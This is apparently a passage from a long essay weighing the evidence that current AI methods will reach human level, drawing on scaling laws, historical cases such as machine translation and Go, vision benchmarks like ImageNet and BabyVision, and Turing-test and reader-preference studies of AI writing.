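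Loss also falls predictably with scale on data other than text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, much smaller than today's, to predict images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. In every case the loss followed a curve of the same form that OpenAI had found for text, a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or computation. The constants differed between kinds of data, and a model trained on a mixture needs a more complicated formula. Still, the shared form makes it less likely that this kind of network will stop improving early on either images or text.

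Researchers have since tested the laws on much larger models. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But when Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with loss, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. So the evidence that loss scales smoothly is much better than the evidence that any given ability does. The laws also describe only the first stage of training, and recent gains have increasingly come from elsewhere.

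### Why a smooth loss is not a forecast of skill

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a story of 1,000 tokens makes sense only if one word near the end is right. A model that raises its probability for that word from 0.01 to 0.5 has learned something important about the story, yet its average loss falls by just 0.004, or about 0.2% of 1.94. Slightly better guesses about commas could lower the loss just as much, and the curve would look the same.

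Small gains in accuracy at each step can also greatly increase how often a model finishes a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of its attempts. At 99%, it finishes 37%. Users would notice that improvement even though the loss would barely change.

The floor *E* is meant to capture unpredictability that limits people as much as machines, not to mark human level. For example, nobody can know for certain how the sentence "My sister's name is" will continue. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, which wrote much less well than people do. A model's having a lower loss than people is therefore not evidence that it writes as well as they do.

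*E* also doesn't set a limit on skill. Its value depends on the dataset, how the data is split into tokens and the formula being fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the DeepMind results and got 1.82 instead of 1.69, a change larger than the formula's entire size term for the 70-billion-parameter model. A model can also approach the floor without being able to do much. Henighan and colleagues estimated that transformers with a billion parameters were nearly perfect at modelling photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, a task that falls far short of seeing. But when they retrained their image models to classify photographs, accuracy kept improving with model size even where the original loss had levelled off.

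Scaling laws therefore strengthen AI Impacts' inference but don't prove it. They make it less likely that progress will suddenly stop, as the tree-climbing image suggests it could. They don't show how low the loss has to go before a model writes or sees as well as people, or that anyone could afford to get it that low.

### The box in the pen

We can't tell from history how often partial success leads to full success, because nobody has a complete list of cases and the famous ones are mostly problems that somebody solved. The known cases can still show what happened when informed critics identified a barrier to further progress.

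The strongest example is machine translation, the field that had made Bar-Hillel a sceptic. Programs of the 1950s looked words up in a mechanical dictionary and applied grammatical rules that people had written. Bar-Hillel's 1960 demonstration used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and readers choose the enclosure at once because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

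His colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people in a sense know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances. The main text of his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), describes high-quality automatic translation as unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

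For decades, Bar-Hillel seemed to be right. A 1966 report distributed by the US National Academy of Sciences found no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, judged that the predictions had largely come true after 35 years. He knew of no estimate that put machines' share of the translation market above 5%, and the research systems that could draw inferences worked only in toy domains.

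Then the method changed almost completely, first to statistics from around 1990 and then to neural networks in the 2010s. Large language models now correctly interpret the sentence as putting the toy box in a playpen. They learned to do this by predicting text, without anyone writing them a rule about the sizes of boxes. Bar-Hillel was wrong to argue that machines could not resolve this sort of ambiguity at all, though they may still fall short of his standard, the average qualified translator, for some languages and some kinds of writing.

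He had come close to describing the solution. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or both. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, all learned in training, take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. In his 1960 survey, he also doubted that machines could consistently translate well unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he thought the field would probably not escape its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach", yet he dismissed speculation about learning machines as premature at best, and it was about half a century early.

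He was right that the dictionaries and grammars of his time would not be enough, but wrong to conclude that no method would be. The early success of those methods was a poor guide to whether they would fully succeed. In 1955, the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise would have led to a wrong prediction, while the weaker version would have led to one that came true after a very long time.

### Chess, Go and the perceptron

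In chess, by contrast, a modified version of the early method was enough, even though it never came to resemble human play. Dreyfus noted that Greenblatt's program once considered 26,000 alternatives for a single move, while a person considers 100 or perhaps 200. He inferred that people must be doing something other than counting through possibilities, and that programs would fail wherever a game became too complex to count through. He was probably right about people, but computers got much faster, programmers improved the search, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining around 200 million positions a second. Data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, summarised in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), show that chess programs improved gradually over about fifty years, from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

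The same approach failed at Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A chess program can also estimate who is ahead largely by adding up the pieces, but nobody found a comparable formula for Go. From 2006, Go programs did without one by playing out many partly random games from each position and favouring the moves that won most often. They became as good as strong amateurs but remained well below professionals.

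Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind closed the gap in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They kept the search and added two kinds of convolutional network, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from millions of positions in human games, then from games the program played against itself. The resulting program, AlphaGo, won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Slate Star Codex describes this as a big leap after fairly gradual progress.

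Go falls between chess and translation. The search methods used in chess could not have mastered Go with any amount of computing power that anyone was likely to pay for, so their success in chess had been a bad predictor. But the missing part, convolutional networks, had already been used for years to recognise images, and it replaced only part of the old design. Search still mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

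Neural networks were once a leading example of a first step that led nowhere. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus recount that by 1956 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had trained a simple network, the perceptron, to tell some patterns apart. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert reported that such machines did well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the problems got harder. They also proved that a network with one layer can't tell whether an odd or even number of points is lit without an absurdly large number of parts. Their proof did not cover networks with several layers, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the approach to them would be "sterile". By 1970 only a few underfunded groups were still working on neural networks.

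That extension is the basis of today's methods. It needed a practical way to train many layers and far more data and computing power, but it kept Rosenblatt's central idea of a network that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Minsky and Papert correctly described the machines they studied, but the stall they saw was weak evidence about the approach, because small networks on 1960s computers would have stalled whether or not larger ones could succeed.

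## How close AI is to people at recognising and understanding images

"Image recognition" covers several tasks, including naming the main object in a photograph, recognising a thing from its outline, following one line through a tangle, and working out how parts fit together in space. How well AI does compared with people varies widely between these tasks. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that, in clinical tests of vision, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at tasks that look much simpler, such as comparing the lengths of lines.

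### Naming objects

The claim that AI sees as well as people goes back to ImageNet. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to build the program that labelled its photographs most accurately. A program learned from the labelled photographs and then labelled 100,000 new ones. Every photograph had one official label but might show several things, so the program could make five guesses, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues' accuracy figures are for a single guess, which is a stricter measure.)

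The best error rate in 2011 was about 26%. In 2012 a convolutional network trained on graphics processors cut it to about 16%, and in 2014 Google's winning network, GoogLeNet, reached 6.7%.

To measure human performance, the organisers, Olga Russakovsky, Jia Deng and colleagues, needed someone who knew all 1,000 categories, which include about 120 breeds of dog. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others while able to see the categories and sample pictures. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller set. The widely quoted human error rate of about 5% is therefore mostly one well-prepared person's score, and an average adult would probably have done much worse.

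A team at Microsoft Research reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, the first below Karpathy's. But his score came from a sample, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{1500}}\approx 0.0057,$$

which puts his true error rate somewhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The February result was too close to call. In December the same laboratory reached 3.57%, which is clearly lower. The new network had 152 layers, with shortcuts that carried a signal past some of them unchanged, and these made it practical to train so many. It was still a convolutional network trained on the same photographs, so a modified version of an existing method was enough to pass a skilled person at this task.

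### Recognising things by shape

An image-recognition network could correctly identify a cat from its fur while ignoring its outline. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues tested whether networks do this, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people almost always answered "cat", while the four networks tended to answer "elephant".

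A test like this shows which cue a network relies on more when shape and texture conflict. As *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out, it doesn't measure how well the network uses either. A network that was excellent at recognising shape but slightly better at texture would seem unable to recognise shape. The study instead uses pairs of pictures with the same local textures arranged differently, so that the same pieces might form a rabbit in one and a teapot in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which it can't do from texture alone.

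Even so, preference for texture is not the whole explanation. In *PLOS ONE* in May 2026, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reported results for five top-performing networks on conflicting pictures that had an outline but no shading. The networks named the object that matched the shape in 35% of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27%. People who were told to go by shape were right in 87% of trials. The two tests were not identical, because nobody can instruct an image classifier to attend to shape. But people's accuracy on shape alone was well above the networks' accuracy on both cues put together, so the networks were worse at the task and did not merely prefer the other answer. (They did choose shape more often than texture, unlike the networks of 2019.)

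The broadest test of this kind, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to a Swiss newspaper report, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline, or were filled with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed its overall shape. Every network did worse than the people when only the silhouette could identify the object, and none matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

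Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reads the study as showing a "structural" problem that more data or larger models won't solve. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Voss also reports that the researchers' leading explanation is ordinary training, since texture reliably predicts the label in millions of photographs and training therefore does little to make a network learn anything harder. Possible remedies include synthetic training images and a loss that penalises mistakes on pictures that show only a shape, and both would modify current methods. The researchers didn't measure how much either would help. Some of the gap could also arise because people see silhouettes on road signs and in picture books, while collections of photographs contain few.

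### Tasks for small children

Image classifiers can only choose from a list of categories. Multimodal models, which take in both text and pictures, can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can test them on much more than classification.

For *Baby Vision* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues collected 388 questions modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. They discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. The 22 kinds of question fall into four groups: spotting fine differences, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional structure, and continuing patterns. One question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core joined to three bins by tangled lines, and the task is to say which bin each item goes into.

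Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best of the models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The gap varied greatly from one kind of question to another:

| Task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Following lines through crossings | 100% | 83.3% |
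| Choosing the correct view of a 3D object | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70.0% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0% | 26.5% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. The comparison with children is rough, since 20 points on a 20-question test is four questions, and the children, 20 in each age group, all came from one school. The comparison with adults is firmer because they answered the full set of questions.

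Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words too early. A person can follow a winding line by eye, but in the example with the bins, Gemini 3 Pro described the route in its written reasoning as a series of directions (left, down, along the bottom) and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. Words are also a poor way to record the exact curve of an edge, which may be why the models did so badly at finding identical figures.

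If putting pictures into words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions so that an image generator could mark its answer on the picture. The best of the three generators they tested got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze. These results don't support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because the generators may have been bad at following instructions or drawing accurate lines, and the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

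Making the models larger helped only a little. In the Chinese Qwen3-VL family, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6% and the one with 235 billion scored 22.2%, but the 8-billion model did slightly worse than the smallest. Letting the largest model reason at length before answering added 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that progress might need changes in design or training "beyond simply increasing model parameters".

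### How fast the scores have changed

By July 2026, the best listed score on BabyVision was 76.3%. If that result is comparable with the original ones, models closed about three fifths of the gap with adults in six months. Larger model size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since it helped Qwen3-VL very little.

The research group Epoch AI tracks a more practical test, in which a model looks at a photograph of partly assembled IKEA furniture and identifies the mistake. The model must work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and compare it with the correct one. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model in November 2025 was right 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026, though it was too slow to guide someone during assembly. The report gives no score for people, so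 these results show progress but not how close AI is to human level.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports two other large gains over the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a particular button or icon in a crowded screenshot, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. On transcribing printed sheet music for string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1, where a higher score means the transcription needs fewer corrections.

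Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what produced these improvements. OpenAI credits work on pre-training (the first stage of training) and on reinforcement learning, but doesn't separate their effects or say which training data it added. Longer reasoning and tools may also have contributed. Some models can write code that enlarges part of a picture, but tools can't explain the gain on ScreenSpot-Pro because OpenAI ran that test without them. If OpenAI's account is right, the gains came from doing more of what current methods already involve, which favours the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise.

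People still far outperform AI on a newer test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, released in October 2026. Its 522 tasks call for intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos. People score 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Scale Labs, which made the test with Elorian, now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at 55.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so it isn't clear which model is better.

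People find BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense about equally easy, but models score lower on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the newer test. The best model scored 76.3% on BabyVision in July, and the best score on Humanity's Sixth Sense several months later is 55.4%. The newer test includes video and may cover skills that are harder for a machine. Or part of the gain on BabyVision may have been specific to that test. Chen and colleagues published the questions, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it on mazes and block-counting puzzles without improving its vision in general.

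### A wall or a lag?

Developers may be able to close the gaps by modifying current methods, or the gaps may remain until someone finds a very different method. Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that closing the gap in shape recognition will take a very different method. Kayyam holds that convolutional networks rely on texture because of their inductive bias toward local patterns. In a purely feed-forward network, information also passes through the layers only once, so the network cannot reconsider the parts of an image in light of the whole. In Kayyam's view, more data or altered training pictures will not fix this.

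The argument covers only one family of networks, though, and a transformer's attention isn't limited to local patterns in the same way. Kato and colleagues' results are more of a problem for current methods, because the networks in their study varied widely in design and all fell short on silhouettes.

The pictures a network trains on also seem to matter. Some researchers have trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improve over time, roughly as an infant's eyesight does. These networks relied on shape more than any previously reported. At least part of the preference for texture therefore comes from the pictures and the order in which a network sees them, and reducing it this way does not require abandoning neural networks or large data sets.

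Large amounts of data can also make up for many of a model's weaknesses. Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues compared children aged three to five with leading vision models (Temple University, 2025). The children did better than all the models except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. People therefore learn to see from far less data, which may mean that their method is different. But AI Impacts' premise is about the level that machines reach. A machine that needs a thousand times as many pictures as a child to do equally well still counts as matching the child, provided that someone can supply the pictures and pay for the training.

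BabyVision's early results also look more like a lag than a limit of current methods. Models released within months of each other scored from 14% to 50%, although they were much closer in general ability. At following lines through crossings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% while several rivals scored zero. If current methods had a common limit at these tasks, the leading models would probably have scored about the same. The spread suggests that some developers had worked on the problem more than others, or had found better ways to solve it.

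Each new test has revealed another wide gap, which is the main reason for caution. The gap between adults and the best model was 44 points on BabyVision when that test appeared in January 2026, and is about 38 on Humanity's Sixth Sense. This is partly because researchers have little use for tests that models already pass, so they look for tasks that models still do badly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. A gap on a new test is therefore much weaker evidence of a limit to today's methods than a gap that stayed the same through several generations of models would be. The silhouette problem comes closest to such a lasting gap, because researchers have reported versions of it since at least 2019. A temporary lag so far better explains the gaps on spatial and tracking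 tasks, though developers may be fixing one visual skill at a time, with a very large number of skills to fix.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. Karpathy's 1,500 images allow a direct comparison with GoogLeNet. Both were right on 1,352 and both were wrong on 30. Karpathy alone was right on 72, and GoogLeNet alone on 46. They therefore agreed, in the sense of both succeeding or both failing, on 92.1% of the images. But two observers who are right nearly all the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, and here chance alone would produce agreement on 88.8%. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

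$$\kappa=\frac{0.921-0.888}{1-0.888}\approx 0.30.$$

A value of 0 would mean that their errors overlapped no more than chance predicts, and 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images. So some pictures were hard for both, but most of the mistakes belonged to one or the other. (Two people would not score 1 either, so 0.30 by itself doesn't show how unusual the network was.)

Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of Karpathy's errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, compared with about 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet had more trouble than Karpathy with small or thin objects, photographs altered with a filter, and drawings and statues of things it could recognise in photographs.

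Later networks are much more accurate but not always more humanlike in this respect. For some years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting activity in the visual areas of primates' brains. More recently the trend has reversed, perhaps because the most accurate networks now use features of pictures that primates don't. AI's errors can also be strange. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen*, a German report on Kato and colleagues' study, mentions that AI sometimes mistook the altered pictures for crossword puzzles.

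Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes an illusion that shifts the spatial coordinates in primates' brains but has no such effect on vision networks. This difference from human vision is a failure in a network used to model the brain, but it could be an advantage in a machine meant to report where things really are.

Because networks and people fail on different images, a network that scores as well as people on a test may do worse than them on other kinds of pictures. Voss suggests that a network with excellent results on ImageNet might miss a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. The *iScience* experiment tested neither, so this remains a guess, but the altered pictures do show that networks can fail on images that people find easy. A network can therefore make fewer mistakes than a person overall and still miss something that almost anyone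 would have seen.

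## How close AI is to people at writing

Researchers can count errors in image recognition because someone has already decided what each photograph shows. Many different stories or replies in a conversation could be equally good, so researchers ask people to judge the writing instead, and the results depend on the question. Someone might mistake a machine's text for a person's and still find it dull, or enjoy a page of it but not a whole book.

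"Human-like language" can mean passing as a person, pleasing readers as much as human writers do, or matching the best authors in long works and in variety. AI has met the first standard in short conversations and the second in short excerpts. The evidence on long works and variety is weaker and less favourable to AI.

### Passing as a person

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its typed conversation from a person's. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the idea to images in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers to six tasks from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In each test, a judge saw an answer and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. Half the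 answers came from people and half from machines.

The three language tasks were writing a caption for a photograph, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation of up to 24 messages. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour in a picture, naming three things in it, and looking around it, for which the models predicted where a person would look. The table shows the human judges' results, and its last column averages the two before it. Judges who guessed would average 50%.

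| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 67% | 46% | 56.5% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 52.5% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 56.5% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 56.5% |

Judges did only slightly better than chance, and about equally badly on language and vision. When Zhang and colleagues had one multimodal model, GPT-4o, do all six tasks, the averages ranged from 44% to 56%, so a single system could pass about as well with images as with words.

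That doesn't mean it could see as well as it could write. A single word gives a judge very little evidence, since "blue" looks the same whether a person or an AI says it. The eye-movement results are even weaker evidence, because when the researchers laid one picture's eye movements over a different picture, judges noticed no more often than they would have by guessing. Naming three things in a photograph requires none of the skills at which AI has done much worse than people, such as recognising silhouettes or counting hidden blocks.

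The AI answers differed from people's in ways that most judges missed. A simple classifier trained on examples of both correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the pictures. Part of its advantage came from the number of examples it trained on. When it was given only as many as people had in a separate training experiment, it did worse than they did on captions but still beat them on word association.

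Passing as a person is also different from doing a task well. If most people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that labels it a wolf imitates people well but is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the captioning models with the best accuracy scores were not consistently the best at imitating people.

Most of the project's judges only read finished exchanges. When judges could ask their own questions, they distinguished GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person every time. They sometimes recognized the model because it refused a question and explained that it was an AI program, as developers train it to do. Judges made some mistakes with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that lacked those safeguards. Some of the project's models are also far behind today's. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), an early version of the project's paper with 25,650 tests, concluded that AI was close to passing.

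### A live Turing test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used newer models and a stricter format. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart should choose the machine half the time.

The researchers ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and online workers, then 396 fifteen-minute games with other online workers. Some models received only some background about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows handwritten rules.

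| System | Wins in 5 minutes | Wins in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA's low scores indicate that interrogators could spot a weak imitator. This matters because a machine would also win half its games if interrogators weren't paying attention. The persona results are therefore good evidence that these models pass for human in short conversations.

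GPT-4.5 could seem more human than a person because interrogators compared each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and it fitted that idea better than many real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done equally well if someone had told them to act like a slangy 19-year-old. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a real person, so to pass, a model has to perform below its best by hiding some of what it knows.

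For this standard, the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise is true. Going from 36% to 73% took a longer set of instructions and no new training. In Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Bergen says the models failed earlier because they lacked information about what would make them seem human, not because they lacked the ability. Fifteen minutes of chat is still a narrow test, and Jones and Bergen think an hour or more, or interrogators with expert knowledge, might give a different result.

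### What readers prefer

Asking readers which of two passages is better written is a stricter test of AI than asking whether a person could plausibly have written its prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with writers who had trained in leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. In total, 28 MFA-trained expert readers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements.

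Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If *p* is the probability that a reader picks the AI excerpt, the ratio compares the odds of that choice with the odds of the opposite one:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds like a preference of eight to one, but it means that readers picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

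| How often readers chose AI | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

When the AI was given instructions and a few examples, experts strongly preferred the human writers' prose, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed.

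This was a small change of method, since the network kept its design and fine-tuning is already part of the usual second stage of training. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the study's price of $25 per million tokens, the remaining $78 pays for training on about three million tokens, roughly 450,000 times fewer than the 1.4 trillion used to train DeepMind's largest model from the 2022 scaling study. For excerpts of this length, fine-tuning on the right books was enough to produce good literary prose, although the first row of the table alone might have suggested that a very different method was needed.

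*When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a University of Michigan interview with one of the researchers, gives a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning makes the difference. With only a short prompt, a model lacks enough information about an author's voice and produces generic "literary" patterns, whereas a fine-tuned model learns that author's rhythms and choice of words. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. But measurable habits, chiefly clichés, explained only about 16% of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much experts disliked it.

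The comparison also favored AI more than the title suggests. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, which they had not trained to do, while the model had been trained on every book the author had published. AI therefore outperformed skilled imitators of Han Kang rather than Han Kang herself. The prompts also specified the content in detail, so neither the writers nor the model had to come up with something worth writing about. Readers preferred the AI's prose for 28 of the 30 authors, but the model had trouble reproducing the style of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, even when its sentences were fluent.

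### Disagreement and labels

Readers often disagree about which text is better. When they judged quality before fine-tuning, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers did prefer AI on average, since random choices would have averaged 50%, but their individual tastes varied widely. When almost any competent text would win about half the time, a score near 50% is weak evidence that a machine writes as well as a person, and a score of 70% or 80% is stronger evidence.

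Readers' judgments of a text also depend on who they think wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing* describes experiments in which thousands of people read poems and stories by ChatGPT. Those who thought a machine had written them gave lower ratings, whatever the style or subject. *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study, found a similar effect with justifications for moral and other choices. Participants agreed less with those they believed came from AI, even when a person had written them.

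Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of a story's text from the effect of labeling its author as human or AI. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*). The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, whether a person or AI had written it. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging (Il Foglio, *If the stories written by AI are more in line*, 2026), but they trusted the "human" label more (Mehrotra, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, 2026).

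The study used only three stories on each side, so AI's small lead depends heavily on which stories the researchers picked, no matter how many people read them. The study is better evidence about the effect of labels, because the same text could carry either label.

AI Impacts' premise is about how well machines perform, not whether people want what they produce, so blind comparisons are the right way to test it. Outside experiments, the belief that AI wrote a text can matter more than the quality of the writing. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals, or had shops withdraw their books, after being accused of using AI.

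### Long works

A 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. It can show whether a writer has a voice, but not whether a character's decision in chapter twenty follows from something in chapter three. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though they thought it was "merely a matter of time" before models could.

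Language models still had trouble writing long stories in 2026. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used four-chapter stories that averaged between 6,500 and 9,400 words, depending on the model. The researchers had to request one chapter at a time, and they dropped several models that broke off, repeated themselves or switched language. The difficulty was greatest among open-source models, so it depends partly on the model. *Fabula* (2026), a project that worked with writers to build a storytelling assistant, lists subtler complaints from earlier research: clichés, little subtext, and predictable, moralising endings.

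One proposed remedy is to give the model an organised memory of its story. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers gave stories from such a system, NarraWorld, an average of 84.5 out of 100, against 80.1 for a method called Full Context. NarraWorld was ten points ahead on style and creativity but slightly behind on the coherence of the fictional world. Its leads are hard to interpret because there were only 15 stories, and two readers of the same story typically differed by nine points on style and creativity. The scores compare AI methods with each other, not with novelists.

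Another remedy is to train on whole books. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarised out-of-copyright novels at several levels, from the premise down to chapters and scenes. They then trained a model to work from a prompt through these summaries to the novel's text. This was partly to undo the habits of models tuned as assistants, which avoid the deception and moral ambiguity that fiction often needs. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on an evaluation of writing quality.

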